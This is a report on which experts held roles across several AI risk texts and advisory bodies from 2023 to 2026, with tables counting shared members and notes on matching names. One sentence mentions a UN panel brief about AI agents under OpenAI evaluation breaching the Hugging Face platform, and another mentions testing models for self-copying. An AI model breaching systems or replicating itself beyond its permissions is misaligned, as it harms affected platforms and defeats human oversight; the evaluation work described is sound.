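# Personnel overlap across AI risk reports, codes and government advisory bodies

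## The reports, codes and advisory bodies, and the roles people held in them

Between 2023 and 2026, governments and international organisations commissioned several texts on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and set up expert bodies to advise them on the subject. The work focused on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems, such as those behind chatbots, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Some specialists wrote, advised on or reviewed more than one of the texts, and some later joined the bodies. How much this overlap matters depends on each text's purpose, who could change its wording, and how much say each person had.

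In this report, an instrument is any report, code, law or standing advisory body through which governments make policy on AI risk, and a shared member is a person with a documented role in two or more instruments. The report covers six kinds of instrument: the International AI Safety Report, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a California working group, the government safety institutes, a scientific panel at the United Nations, and another scientific panel under the EU's AI Act. None of the texts binds an AI company by itself, but the EU's two instruments come closest because both are tied to a statute.

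### The International AI Safety Report

The Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to chair the Report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice on the Report's procedures. Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, counted 75 contributors to the interim edition of May 2024. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, gave 96 for the first full edition, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gave over 100 for the second, published in February 2026. Each edition synthesizes existing research and makes no policy recommendations, and no government has to act on it.

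The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives its Chair, Bengio, final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel of nominees from about 30 countries, the UN, and later the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The nominees meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts, and the Chair and the secretariat try to bring them to agreement. If that fails, the Chair decides, and a nominee who still disagrees may have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

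The UK government said the nominees oversaw the interim edition. Judging by the rules, which let them advise, this overstates their role. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition that the nominees "provided technical feedback only". That edition is also narrower than its predecessor, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to focus on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the new UN panel.

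### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. The Code of Practice explains how providers can meet those duties. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for these rules, organised the drafting. It appointed independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups, and the work began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. According to the Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the drafting period, participants commented in meetings or in writing within two weeks, and model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

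The European Commission's call for participants gave the chairs the job of synthesising submissions. The chairs and vice-chairs also wrote the first draft, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The final text of 10 July 2025 has three separately authored chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

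It is less clear who had the last word on the Code than on the Report. The chairs settled the wording, but the Code would have been of little use if the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, had found it inadequate. Both approved it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signing is voluntary, but that signatories can show compliance with the AI Act by following the Code, while other providers must show it by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A line in that chapter has practical consequences that a line in the International AI Safety Report lacks, because a company may have to organise its testing around it.

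### The California working group

On 29 September 2024, one day before the EU meeting, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three people to lead a report on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. He had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of such models, that same month. The co-leads were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final report on 17 June.

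*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists two lead writers, five senior advisers, a writing and editing group of thirteen, and two dozen reviewers of the draft. The co-leads collected the comments and issued the final text for the governor and the legislature to consider. The report has no legal force and takes no side on any bill. It offers policy principles on matters such as transparency, whistleblower protection and the reporting of harmful incidents, whereas the International AI Safety Report's rules exclude recommendations. An idea included in the international report as a description of the evidence could therefore appear in the California report as a reason for a policy.

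### The safety institutes

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. It produces many outputs, so there is no single text over which one person could have final say. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States created a counterpart at about the same time. The UK institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in early 2025, is part of a government department and has no regulatory powers over companies.

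The UK institute also hosts the Report's secretariat (UK government, 2025). The first full edition lists eight institute staff in the secretariat and the 2026 edition lists nine, alongside people from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the Chair on the choice of writers, collates the nominees' comments, coordinates the edits and helps make the text suitable for a policy audience. Its staff have no authority over the wording, but they work more closely with the text than most reviewers do.

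### The two scientific panels of 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country or affiliation. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add thematic briefs. Its mandate excludes military AI.

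The Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates. The Inquirer reported that the Trump administration complained of a "nontransparent" selection. On 3 March the members elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel published a preliminary report in July and its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September. The brief assesses a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating.

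The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* states that the Panel's findings need no UN review or approval and that the Panel sets no rules. It is less clear how the members settle disagreements. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticizes the report for not explaining how members decide on content when they have no consensus. The UK's rules for the International AI Safety Report do specify this.

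The EU AI Act Scientific Panel has a narrower job and more formal power. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, as the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU or other European Economic Area countries. It also bars anyone whose job or contract with an AI provider could affect their independence. Members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model by simple majority. The AI Office must process the alert within two weeks and decide whether to act, for example by demanding information from the provider, or close the matter.

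### Three texts in draft at once

The International AI Safety Report, the EU Code and the California report were all in progress in the autumn of 2024.

| Date | International AI Safety Report | EU Code of Practice | California working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim edition | | |
| 29–30 September 2024 | | Chairs start work (30th) | Governor's request (29th) |
| 14 November 2024 | | First draft | |
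| 5 December 2024 | Writing period ends | | |
| 11 December 2024 | | | Co-leads announce work on a draft |
| 19 December 2024 | | Second draft | |
| 29 January 2025 | First full edition | | |
| 11 March 2025 | | Third draft | |
| 18 March 2025 | | | Draft for comment |
| 17 June 2025 | | | Final report |
| 10 July 2025 | | Final text | |

The Report and the Code overlap most clearly. The Report's writing period coincided with the EU chairs' work for a little over nine weeks, and the first EU draft appeared three weeks before that period ended. The California group overlapped less with the Report. Six days after the Report's writing period closed, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) described the group as only "beginning its work". The group's drafting coincided mainly with the later rounds of the EU Code.

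These dates affect what a similarity between two texts can prove. Someone who works on two texts can carry unpublished ideas from one to the other, but once a text is public, anyone can borrow from it. The full Report was published on 29 January 2025, so a shared member isn't needed to explain a matching phrase in the California report of June 2025. A match between the Report and the EU draft of November 2024 would be stronger evidence that a shared member carried the idea across, provided that the interim edition, public since May 2024, did not already contain it.

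### How much say each role gave

People named in the same document can have very different amounts of influence over its text. Chairs and writers have the most, advisers and government nominees have less, and reviewers and people thanked in the acknowledgements have the least. For example, in the International AI Safety Report, the Chair decides the wording and the writers produce it. Nominees have a right to meetings, an attempt at agreement and, if that fails, a footnote recording their dissent. Reviewers from companies and civil society send comments, which the writers "incorporate [...] where appropriate", but have no right to record a dissent.

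One person can have different amounts of influence over different documents. Bengio chaired the Report but was one of the two dozen reviewers of the California document. His involvement in both is weak evidence about the California document's wording, which other people decided.

The role levels are still crude. Contributions within the California writing and editing group ranged from initial drafting to editorial review and analysis of feedback. All 40 members of the UN panel are authors of a kind, though each is only one voice in 40. On the EU panel, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for a given task, so most members may never work on a particular opinion. Formal say also differs from actual influence, since a reviewer with a good argument may change a paragraph that a co-author never read. A role level therefore shows only a person's opportunity to shape the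 text. The nominees have little say over the text, but according to the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, they are also meant to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

Being named on a text does not commit a person to every sentence in it. The first full edition of the Report says that it "does not represent the views of the Chair", any individual writer or adviser, or the supporting governments, although the Chair bears ultimate responsibility for the Report. The 2026 edition says "does not necessarily represent". The California disclaimer instead separates the report from the contributors' employers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claimed a broad consensus for its July report but expected no member to endorse every point. A contributor's beliefs therefore can't be inferred from any of these documents, but one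 can compare their wording and ask who was in a position to put it there.

### What a framing is

The thing to look for is a framing, a way of dividing up or describing a problem that influences what a text treats as important. One example is the "evidence dilemma", Bengio and colleagues' term for the position of policymakers who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Anyone who accepts this description will see AI policy largely as a problem of timing. Someone who began by asking who should pay for the harm, or who should have to prove that a model is safe, would describe the same shortage of evidence differently and might ask for different laws.

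The UN panel also used the phrase "evidence dilemma" in July 2026, with Bengio as co-chair. He may have introduced it, another of the 40 members may have read it in the Report, which had been public for months, or the members may simply have found it apt. The same uncertainty applies to every resemblance among the six instruments, so the question is whether shared members brought framings from one instrument to another or the framings spread some other way.

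## Who sat on more than one instrument

Thirty-three people had a named role in at least two of five instruments: the International AI Safety Report, the EU Code, the California report, the UN panel and the EU panel. They make up about a tenth of the 318 people on the five published lists. This count gives reviewers and chairs equal weight. Excluding reviewers and people who were only thanked leaves 21, and also excluding advisers and government nominees leaves 13. Yoshua Bengio is the only person with a role in all five instruments. The count leaves out the safety institutes because they have employees and no comparable list of contributors.

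### What the count includes

The 2025 edition of the Report, which Bengio chaired, has 96 contributors: the Chair, a scientific lead, a lead writer, 28 other writers, 32 senior advisers and 33 nominees. The secretariat also thanked six people by name for their support and comments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) leaves the nominees out of its contributor pages and refers readers to a website, but its published author list includes them and has 92 names. Its acknowledgements add 71 informal reviewers. Sixty-four people are on both the 2025 contributor list and the 2026 author list, so the two editions together have 124 people at the level of adviser or above, or 198 with the reviewers and the six people thanked.

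For the Code, only the 13 chairs and vice-chairs count, because the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the text to them. Including the participants who commented would make the list much longer but tell us little about who shaped the wording. The count also includes 47 people for California (the 23 authors and 24 reviewers whom Bommasani and colleagues named), 40 for the UN panel and 60 for the EU panel.

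Each person counts once per instrument, at the highest level they reached there. Daniel Privitera, who runs the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin, was lead writer of the 2025 Report and an adviser to the Chair in 2026, so he counts as a writer. Panel members count at the top level because they produce the panel's work together. This favours the EU panel, where many members may never draft an opinion.

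The count probably misses some people, because dozens of organisations reviewed the Report without naming the staff who wrote the comments. For example, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reviewed both editions, and four of the California authors had a Carnegie affiliation, but nobody has published who wrote Carnegie's comments. The count also omits the interim edition of May 2024.

The table gives every shared member and the role in each instrument. The four people with three or more instruments come first.

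| Person | International AI Safety Report | EU Code | California report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, 2025 and 2026 | Chair, technical risk mitigation | Reviewer | Co-chair | Member |
| Markus Anderljung | Informal reviewer, 2026 | Vice-chair, governance | Reviewer | | Member |
| Rishi Bommasani | Writer, 2025 and 2026 | Vice-chair, transparency | Lead writer | | |
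| Miles Brundage | Informal reviewer, 2026 | | Reviewer | | Member |
| Daniel Privitera | Lead writer, 2025; adviser to the Chair, 2026 | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation | | | |
| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | Chair, governance | | | |
| Nuria Oliver | Spain's nominee, 2025 and 2026 | Co-chair, transparency | | | |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Thanked, 2025 | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation | | | |
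| Anka Reuel | | Vice-chair, governance | Writing and editing group | | |
| Matthias Samwald | | Chair, risk assessment | | | Member |
| Céline Castets-Renard | | Vice-chair, copyright | | | Member |
| Scott Singer | Writer, 2026 | | Lead writer | | |
| Inioluwa Deborah Raji | Writer, 2025 | | Writing and editing group | | |
| Percy Liang | Senior adviser, 2025 | | Senior adviser | | |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser, 2025 | | Senior adviser | | |
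| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Informal reviewer, 2026 | | Co-lead | | |
| Elena Cryst | Informal reviewer, 2026 | | Writing and editing group | | |
| Jessica Newman | Writer, 2025 and 2026 | | Reviewer | | |
| Arvind Narayanan | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | | Reviewer | | |
| David Evan Harris | Informal reviewer, 2026 | | Reviewer | | |
| Helen Toner | Informal reviewer, 2026 | | Reviewer | | |
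| Maksym Andriushchenko | Chapter lead, 2026 | | | | Member |
| Charlotte Stix | Writer, 2026 | | | | Member |
| Mantas Mazeika | Writer, 2025 | | | | Member |
| Fredrik Heintz | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | | | | Member |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Informal reviewer, 2026 | | | | Chair |
| Adam Gleave | Informal reviewer, 2026 | | | | Member |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Informal reviewer, 2026 | | | | Member |
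| Marius Hobbhahn | Informal reviewer, 2026 | | | | Member |
| Hoda Heidari | Writer, 2025 | | | Member | |
| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | | | Member | |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | | | Member | |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India's nominee, 2025 and 2026 | | | Member | |

The choice of role level changes the number of shared members much more than their share of everyone counted.

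| Who counts | People in all five instruments | In two or more | In three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs, writers and panel members | 166 | 13 | 2 |
| Also advisers and nominees | 236 | 21 | 2 |
| Also reviewers and people thanked | 318 | 33 | 4 |

Each step down adds both shared members and people who appear only once, so the proportion stays between 8% and 10%. Citing 33 shared members makes the overlap look larger than citing 13, but both counts are correct readings of the same lists.

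The number of instruments a person was involved in is also a poor guide to their influence. Brundage was involved in three and Privitera in two, but Brundage reviewed two texts and then joined a panel of 60, while Privitera was the lead writer of one text and a vice-chair for the other.

### The EU Code's chairs and vice-chairs

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) introduces the 13 chairs and vice-chairs and their working groups in its opening pages. Three of them had chaired or written the 2025 Report: Bengio, Privitera and Bommasani, a Stanford researcher on the societal impact of AI models. Including advisers and nominees adds Schaake, a former Member of the European Parliament, and Oliver, a computer scientist who directs the ELLIS Alicante Foundation, for a total of five. Including people thanked or consulted in either edition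 adds Rajkumar and Anderljung, for a total of seven. The other six have no named role in either edition.

The seven were spread unevenly over the Code's working groups. The chair and both vice-chairs of the group on technical risk mitigation (Bengio, Privitera and Rajkumar) had a link to the Report, but none of their three counterparts in the group on risk identification and assessment did. That group's chair was Samwald, of the Medical University of Vienna, and its vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, and Alexander Zacherl, a systems designer. Since this group's subject was identifying risks, its lack of links to the Report counts against explaining the Code's list of risks by the people who worked on both documents. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because the four groups worked "in close collaboration" and chairs could have influenced one another's sections.

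Anderljung's only role in the Report was as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, whose planning phase lasted until July 2025, the month the Commission received the final Code. His review very probably came after his work on the Code ended, so it could explain how an idea got from the Code into the Report, but not the reverse. The other six of the seven had a documented link to the Report while the Code was still in draft, though one of them, Rajkumar, was only thanked.

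Some of this overlap was public from the day the work began. IEU Monitoring (2024), a website that republishes EU announcements, carried the Commission's biographies of the 13. Oliver's entry included her seat on the Report's advisory panel, and Privitera's included his job as the Report's lead writer. Bengio's entry listed his Turing Award and his posts in Montreal but omitted that he chaired the Report.

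Shortly before the Commission announced the 13 experts, three members of the European Parliament, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, asked it how it was selecting the chairs. *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (Kroet, 2024) reports that they had no answer by the time the names came out. The experts had to apply by 25 August 2024, and the AI Office chose among the applicants based on expertise, experience, independence (including having no financial interests), and gender and geographic diversity. None of these published criteria concerned work on other AI risk texts, as a qualification or a conflict of interest.

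Ten of the 13 also appear in another instrument if the California report and the panels are counted. Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student, helped write the California report, and Samwald and Castets-Renard, a law professor in Ottawa, later joined the EU panel. Only Ziosi, Zacherl and Alexander Peukert, a copyright lawyer in Frankfurt, appear nowhere else. No other instrument has such a high proportion of shared members, though in a group of 13 each person accounts for almost eight percentage points.

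### The California authors and reviewers

Seven of the 23 California authors also worked on the Report, three as writers, two as senior advisers and two as informal reviewers. The running totals of three, five and seven happen to match those for the overlap between the Code and the Report. Bommasani and Singer, the two lead writers in California, wrote for the 2026 Report, and Bommasani also wrote for the 2025 edition. Raji, a Berkeley researcher in the California writing and editing group, wrote for the 2025 edition. Liang and Song were senior advisers to both projects. Cuéllar, one of the three California co-leads, and Cryst, of the writing and editing group, were informal reviewers of the 2026 Report.

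Much of this overlap dates from after the California report was finished in June 2025. Singer, Cuéllar and Cryst have no named role in the 2025 edition of the Report. Only Bommasani, Raji, Liang and Song had worked on the Report before or during the California drafting, so they are the only authors who could have brought unpublished knowledge of it to California. The lists are equally consistent with knowledge passing from California to the Report, because both California lead writers later wrote for the Report's next edition.

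Seven of the 24 people who reviewed the California draft also had a role in the Report. Bengio, Narayanan and Newman already had roles in the 2025 edition, as Chair, senior adviser and writer respectively. Anderljung, Brundage, Harris and Toner were informal reviewers in 2026. The level of role matters in cases such as Narayanan's and Newman's. Newman helped write both editions of the Report but only commented on the California draft, so she is not a shared member if reviewers don't count.

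Fifteen of the California report's 23 authors and 17 of its 24 reviewers appear in none of the other four instruments. Its co-leads drew on scholars from their own institutions and recruited reviewers from fields less common on the other lists, such as law and public policy. The reviewers include the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Pamela Samuelson and the former Homeland Security secretary Janet Napolitano. Two authors, Bommasani and Reuel, were also vice-chairs for the EU Code, and two reviewers, Bengio and Anderljung, were a chair and a vice-chair for it. Reuel is the only person with a named role in both the Code and the California report but not in the Report.

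### Who appears in all three texts

Bommasani is the only person who was a chair or writer of the Report, the Code and the California report. He is still the only person with a role in all three if advisers and nominees are counted. Schaake and Oliver advised on the Report but had no role in the California report, and Liang and Song advised on both reports but had no role in the Code. Counting reviewers and people thanked as well adds Bengio and Anderljung.

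Bommasani had much more say in some of the texts than in others. He was one of 28 people in the 2025 Report's writing group and one of 24 in the 2026 group, but one of only two lead writers of the California report. He was the Code's vice-chair for transparency, which covers the documentation that providers keep about their models. The other three working groups wrote the commitments on the gravest risks. So although he was the only person who wrote for all three texts, he was not an officer for the chapter of the Code that most resembles the Report. Bengio and Anderljung were officers for that chapter, but they were only reviewers of the California report.

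Nobody had a leading role in writing about severe risks in all three places. Three people had some role in all three, but only one of them helped write all three.

### The two panels of 2026

The panels began work after the three texts had appeared, so their members could bring experience from those texts. But the mix of members differs greatly between panels.

The UN panel's 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists many computer scientists, as well as a specialist in children's rights, a physician who leads AI work at a health organisation and a professor of physics. Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank also sit on the panel.

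The EU panel has a narrower membership. The European Commission recruited for skills such as evaluating what general-purpose models can do, assessing cyber offence risks and measuring computing power. It allowed at most three nationals of any one country and, between equally qualified candidates, preferred the under-represented gender. Of the 60 members, 49 are nationals of EU or other European Economic Area countries, one more than the rules require. Most members work in academia, and ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counted ten of its affiliates on the panel. The members chose Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

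Five members of the UN panel had a role in the Report. Bengio, who chairs the Report, is a co-chair of the panel. Heidari, of Carnegie Mellon University, wrote for the 2025 edition. Ludermir and Schölkopf were senior advisers to both editions, and Ravindran was India's nominee for both. All five did more than review a draft, so the count is the same whether or not reviewers are included. Apart from Bengio, none of the five had a role in the Code, the California report or the EU panel.

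Eleven members of the EU panel had a role in the Report, six of them only as informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. Bengio chaired the Report, Andriushchenko, Stix and Mazeika were writers, and Heintz was a senior adviser. The six reviewers were Anderljung, Brundage, Gleave, Hernández-Orallo, Hobbhahn and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Four panel members had led working groups on the Code: Bengio, Anderljung, Samwald and Castets-Renard. Bengio, Anderljung and Brundage had reviewed the California draft, and no California author joined the panel.

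In total, 13 of the EU panel's 60 members sat on more than one instrument, compared with five of the UN panel's 40. This may be partly because the EU panel's subject, the risks of general-purpose models, is close to that of the Report and of the Code's safety chapter. The UN panel also had to represent all five of the UN's regions.

Comparing the two panels with each other gives one name, Bengio. The panels have 100 seats between them, and 99 people fill them.

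### Errors that matching names invites

All of these counts depend on recognising the same person in different lists, and exact string matching would get several wrong. Anderljung appears as "Anderjlung" in the California report and as "Anderlung" in the body of the biography that IEU Monitoring republished. Exact matching would miss him among the California reviewers and reduce the number of people in all three texts from three to two.

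Some people appear under different forms of their names, so an exact match would miscount them. Raji is "Deborah Raji" in the 2025 Report and "Inioluwa Deborah Raji" in the California report, and both lists place her at Berkeley. Missing her would leave Bommasani as the only California author with a writer's role in the 2025 Report. Cuéllar is "Mariano-Florentino" as a California co-lead and "Tino", his usual short name, among the Report's informal reviewers. Missing him would remove one of the co-leads, who had the most say over the California text, from the overlap. Within the Report, "Gopal Ramchurn" in one edition is "Sarvapali D. Ramchurn" in the author list of the next, so an exact match would count him twice.

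Differences in how names are written cause similar trouble. ELLIS (2026) announced the UN panel's members with "Bernhard Schoelkopf" in the headline and "Schölkopf" in the text. The Report places him at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and his UN biography calls him a professor at ETH Zurich, but the ELLIS announcement helps confirm his identity by connecting him with both Tübingen and the UN panel. Korea's nominee is "Kyoung Mu Lee" in both editions of the Report and "Lee Kyoung Mu" in the UK government's list of nominees from July 2025.

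Affiliations help, but they can also be wrong. The UK government's list gives Lee the job title of Nigeria's nominee, an adviser to a Nigerian minister, apparently through a copying error, while the 2025 Report has him at Seoul National University. The UK list also shows the nominees at a date between the two editions and matches neither. It includes Guillaume Avrin of France, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland and Abby Warren of the United States, but the 2026 edition does not list them as authors. This turnover does not affect the overlap, because Oliver and Ravindran, the only nominees who are shared members, appear on all three lists.

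Matching names too loosely creates the opposite error, merging different people. A program that tolerates small differences in spelling could merge Tom David, a French member of the EU panel, with Tom Davidson, who wrote for the 2026 Report. Matching on surnames alone would merge Dawn Song, who advised on the Report and in California, with Haitao Song of the UN panel, and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the Report, with Cassidy Nelson of the EU panel. It would also confuse several people named Fox, Ho, Lee and Zhang.

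The weakest matches depend on a name alone. The Report lists its informal reviewers without affiliations, and ten of the 33 shared members appear in it only as informal reviewers. Mistaken identity is unlikely because the names are distinctive, and several include a middle name or an unusual spelling. One such mistake would lower the total by one or, for Anderljung or Brundage, reduce the number of instruments listed for them.

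### The shape of the overlap

Of the 318 people, 285 appear in one instrument and 29 in two. Bommasani and Brundage appear in three, Anderljung in four and Bengio in five. Each row of the next table gives the number of an instrument's people who also appear in each of the others. The counts include reviewers and people thanked.

| | People | Shared members | In the Report | In the EU Code | In the California report | On the UN panel | On the EU panel |
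|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 198 | 30 | | 7 | 14 | 5 | 11 |
| EU Code | 13 | 10 | 7 | | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| California report | 47 | 15 | 14 | 4 | | 1 | 3 |
| UN panel | 40 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | | 1 |
| EU panel | 60 | 13 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 1 | |

Thirty of the 33 shared members have a role in the Report, all but Reuel, Samwald and Castets-Renard. This is partly because of the Report's size. It includes almost two-thirds of all the people counted, so it would have the most overlap even if people were chosen at random. The lists alone are not enough to determine whether the counts are higher than chance would produce.

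Not counting reviewers and people thanked, each of the other four instruments shares exactly five people with the Report. Five people make up more than a third of the Code's chairs and vice-chairs, about a fifth of the California authors, an eighth of the UN panel and a twelfth of the EU panel. The chairs and vice-chairs, who had the most say over the Code, were much more likely to have worked on the Report than the members of either panel.

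Few people worked on more than one instrument other than the Report. Bengio and Anderljung make up half of the people shared by the Code and the California report, half of those shared by the Code and the EU panel, and two of the three shared by the California report and the EU panel. Without Bengio, the UN panel would still have four members who had worked on the Report, but it would share nobody with the Code, the California report or the EU panel.

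## Safety institute staff as links

The table of shared members omits the safety institutes, so it misses people who connect the other instruments from inside a government testing body. Some UK institute staff help run the International AI Safety Report, some outside experts have sat on the institute's advisory board, and at least one early official later helped write the EU Code. These roles give people very different access to a text, and for several the only public evidence is a job title.

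### The secretariat

Fourteen UK institute employees have worked in the Report's secretariat across its two full editions. Only three of them, Lambrini Das, Freya Hempleman and Hannah Merchant, are listed in both editions (Bengio; Bengio and colleagues). Mila had two people in the secretariat for the first edition and five for the second, and Jonathan Barry and Benjamin Prud'homme served on both.

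Under the UK government's rules of February 2024, the secretariat handles the recruitment of the writers, sets up the panel of government nominees and convenes its meetings. It also meets the Chair regularly and advises him on all his duties. Its staff have to turn comments from some 30 governments into a set of edits, and whoever sorts those comments could make an objection look central or marginal.

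Under the rules, the Chair makes the decisions and the writers draft the text. Both full editions state that the writers, led by the Chair, had full discretion over the content. In his 2025 foreword, Bengio wrote that the UK government had agreed to the writers' "complete independence".

The rules that governed the 2026 edition are less clear. The UK government wrote the 2024 rules for the interim edition and the first full one, and intended to review them before any further report. Its notice on the Report, as it stood in October 2025, recorded a new list of nominees but no revision of the rules. The best evidence of how the 2026 edition was written is therefore its writers' own statement that they had full discretion.

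The secretariat probably had little influence on the Report's risk categories. Both editions divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, although 11 of the 14 UK staff worked on only one edition. This continuity suggests that the categories came from the Chair, the writers and the earlier text. Staff are more likely to have carried working vocabulary between the institute and the Report. People who coordinate edits and adapt a text for policymakers spend months choosing between terms, and they can bring terms from the institute or take them back there. But the Report credits no phrase to any member of the secretariat, so this remains a possibility.

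Institute researchers could also influence the Report by giving feedback. In the 2025 edition, the secretariat thanked Geoffrey Irving, among others, for "support, comments and feedback". Irving was one of the AI Security Institute's three research directors in 2024, according to the institute. It is unclear from the acknowledgement which of these he gave. A research director's comments on a chapter about testing could matter more than a secretariat member's edits, but the writers were free to ignore such comments.

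Civil servants were more closely involved in the writing in Singapore. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, by Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), followed a scientific meeting on AI safety in May 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, provided its secretariat and two of its seven writing coordinators. Denise Wong, Singapore's nominee for the 2025 Report, also worked for the agency. Three of the other five coordinators had worked on the Report. Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng wrote for both full editions, and Sören Mindermann was the first edition's scientific lead. If the Singapore text resembles the Report, the three people who wrote for both are a more obvious explanation than the officials.

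### The 2023 advisory board

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that the government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report of 7 September, introduced seven initial members of an expert advisory board:

- Yoshua Bengio
- Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had led a team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center
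- Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair and one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit
- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges

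Two months later, the UK commissioned Bengio to chair the Report. In 2024 he was still on the institute's advisory board, as were Keast-Butler and Collins, so he was advising the institute while its staff served as his secretariat. Counting this seat, Bengio has a documented role in all six kinds of instrument, though less is public about it than about his other roles. The progress report gives short biographies of the board members but doesn't cover what they advised or how often they met.

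BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Christiano as the US institute's head of AI safety, on a leadership team of seven that included the director, Elizabeth Kelly. He is the clearest personal connection between the British and American institutes, though the evidence is only two appointments. None of the seven appears on the contributor pages of either full edition of the Report, so the connection did not, at least formally, extend to the Report itself.

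Clifford became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and left at the end of July 2025, as Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, succeeded him and divided her time between the two jobs.

An advisory board can help set an agenda, and the Taskforce's agenda resembled parts of the later texts. Hogarth's two examples of danger in September 2023 were AI systems that write software, which could worsen cyber threats, and systems that model biology, which could worsen biological ones. The Taskforce also announced a partnership with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep operating without human help. All three subjects have counterparts among the risks in the EU Code's safety chapter. However,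 the progress report does not attribute any of them to the board, and the government published it online a year before the EU chairs started work, so anyone drafting the Code could have found the same subjects there.

### Moves between jobs

Nitarshan Rajkumar is the best-documented case of someone moving from the UK government to the Code. He paused his doctorate in April 2023 to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the Taskforce. When Hogarth arrived that June, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth wrote that he had "materially influenced" the UK's investment in frontier AI safety. In September 2024, Rajkumar became a vice-chair of the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, where he helped write the Code. In January 2025, the Report's secretariat thanked him for commenting on or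 otherwise supporting the Report.

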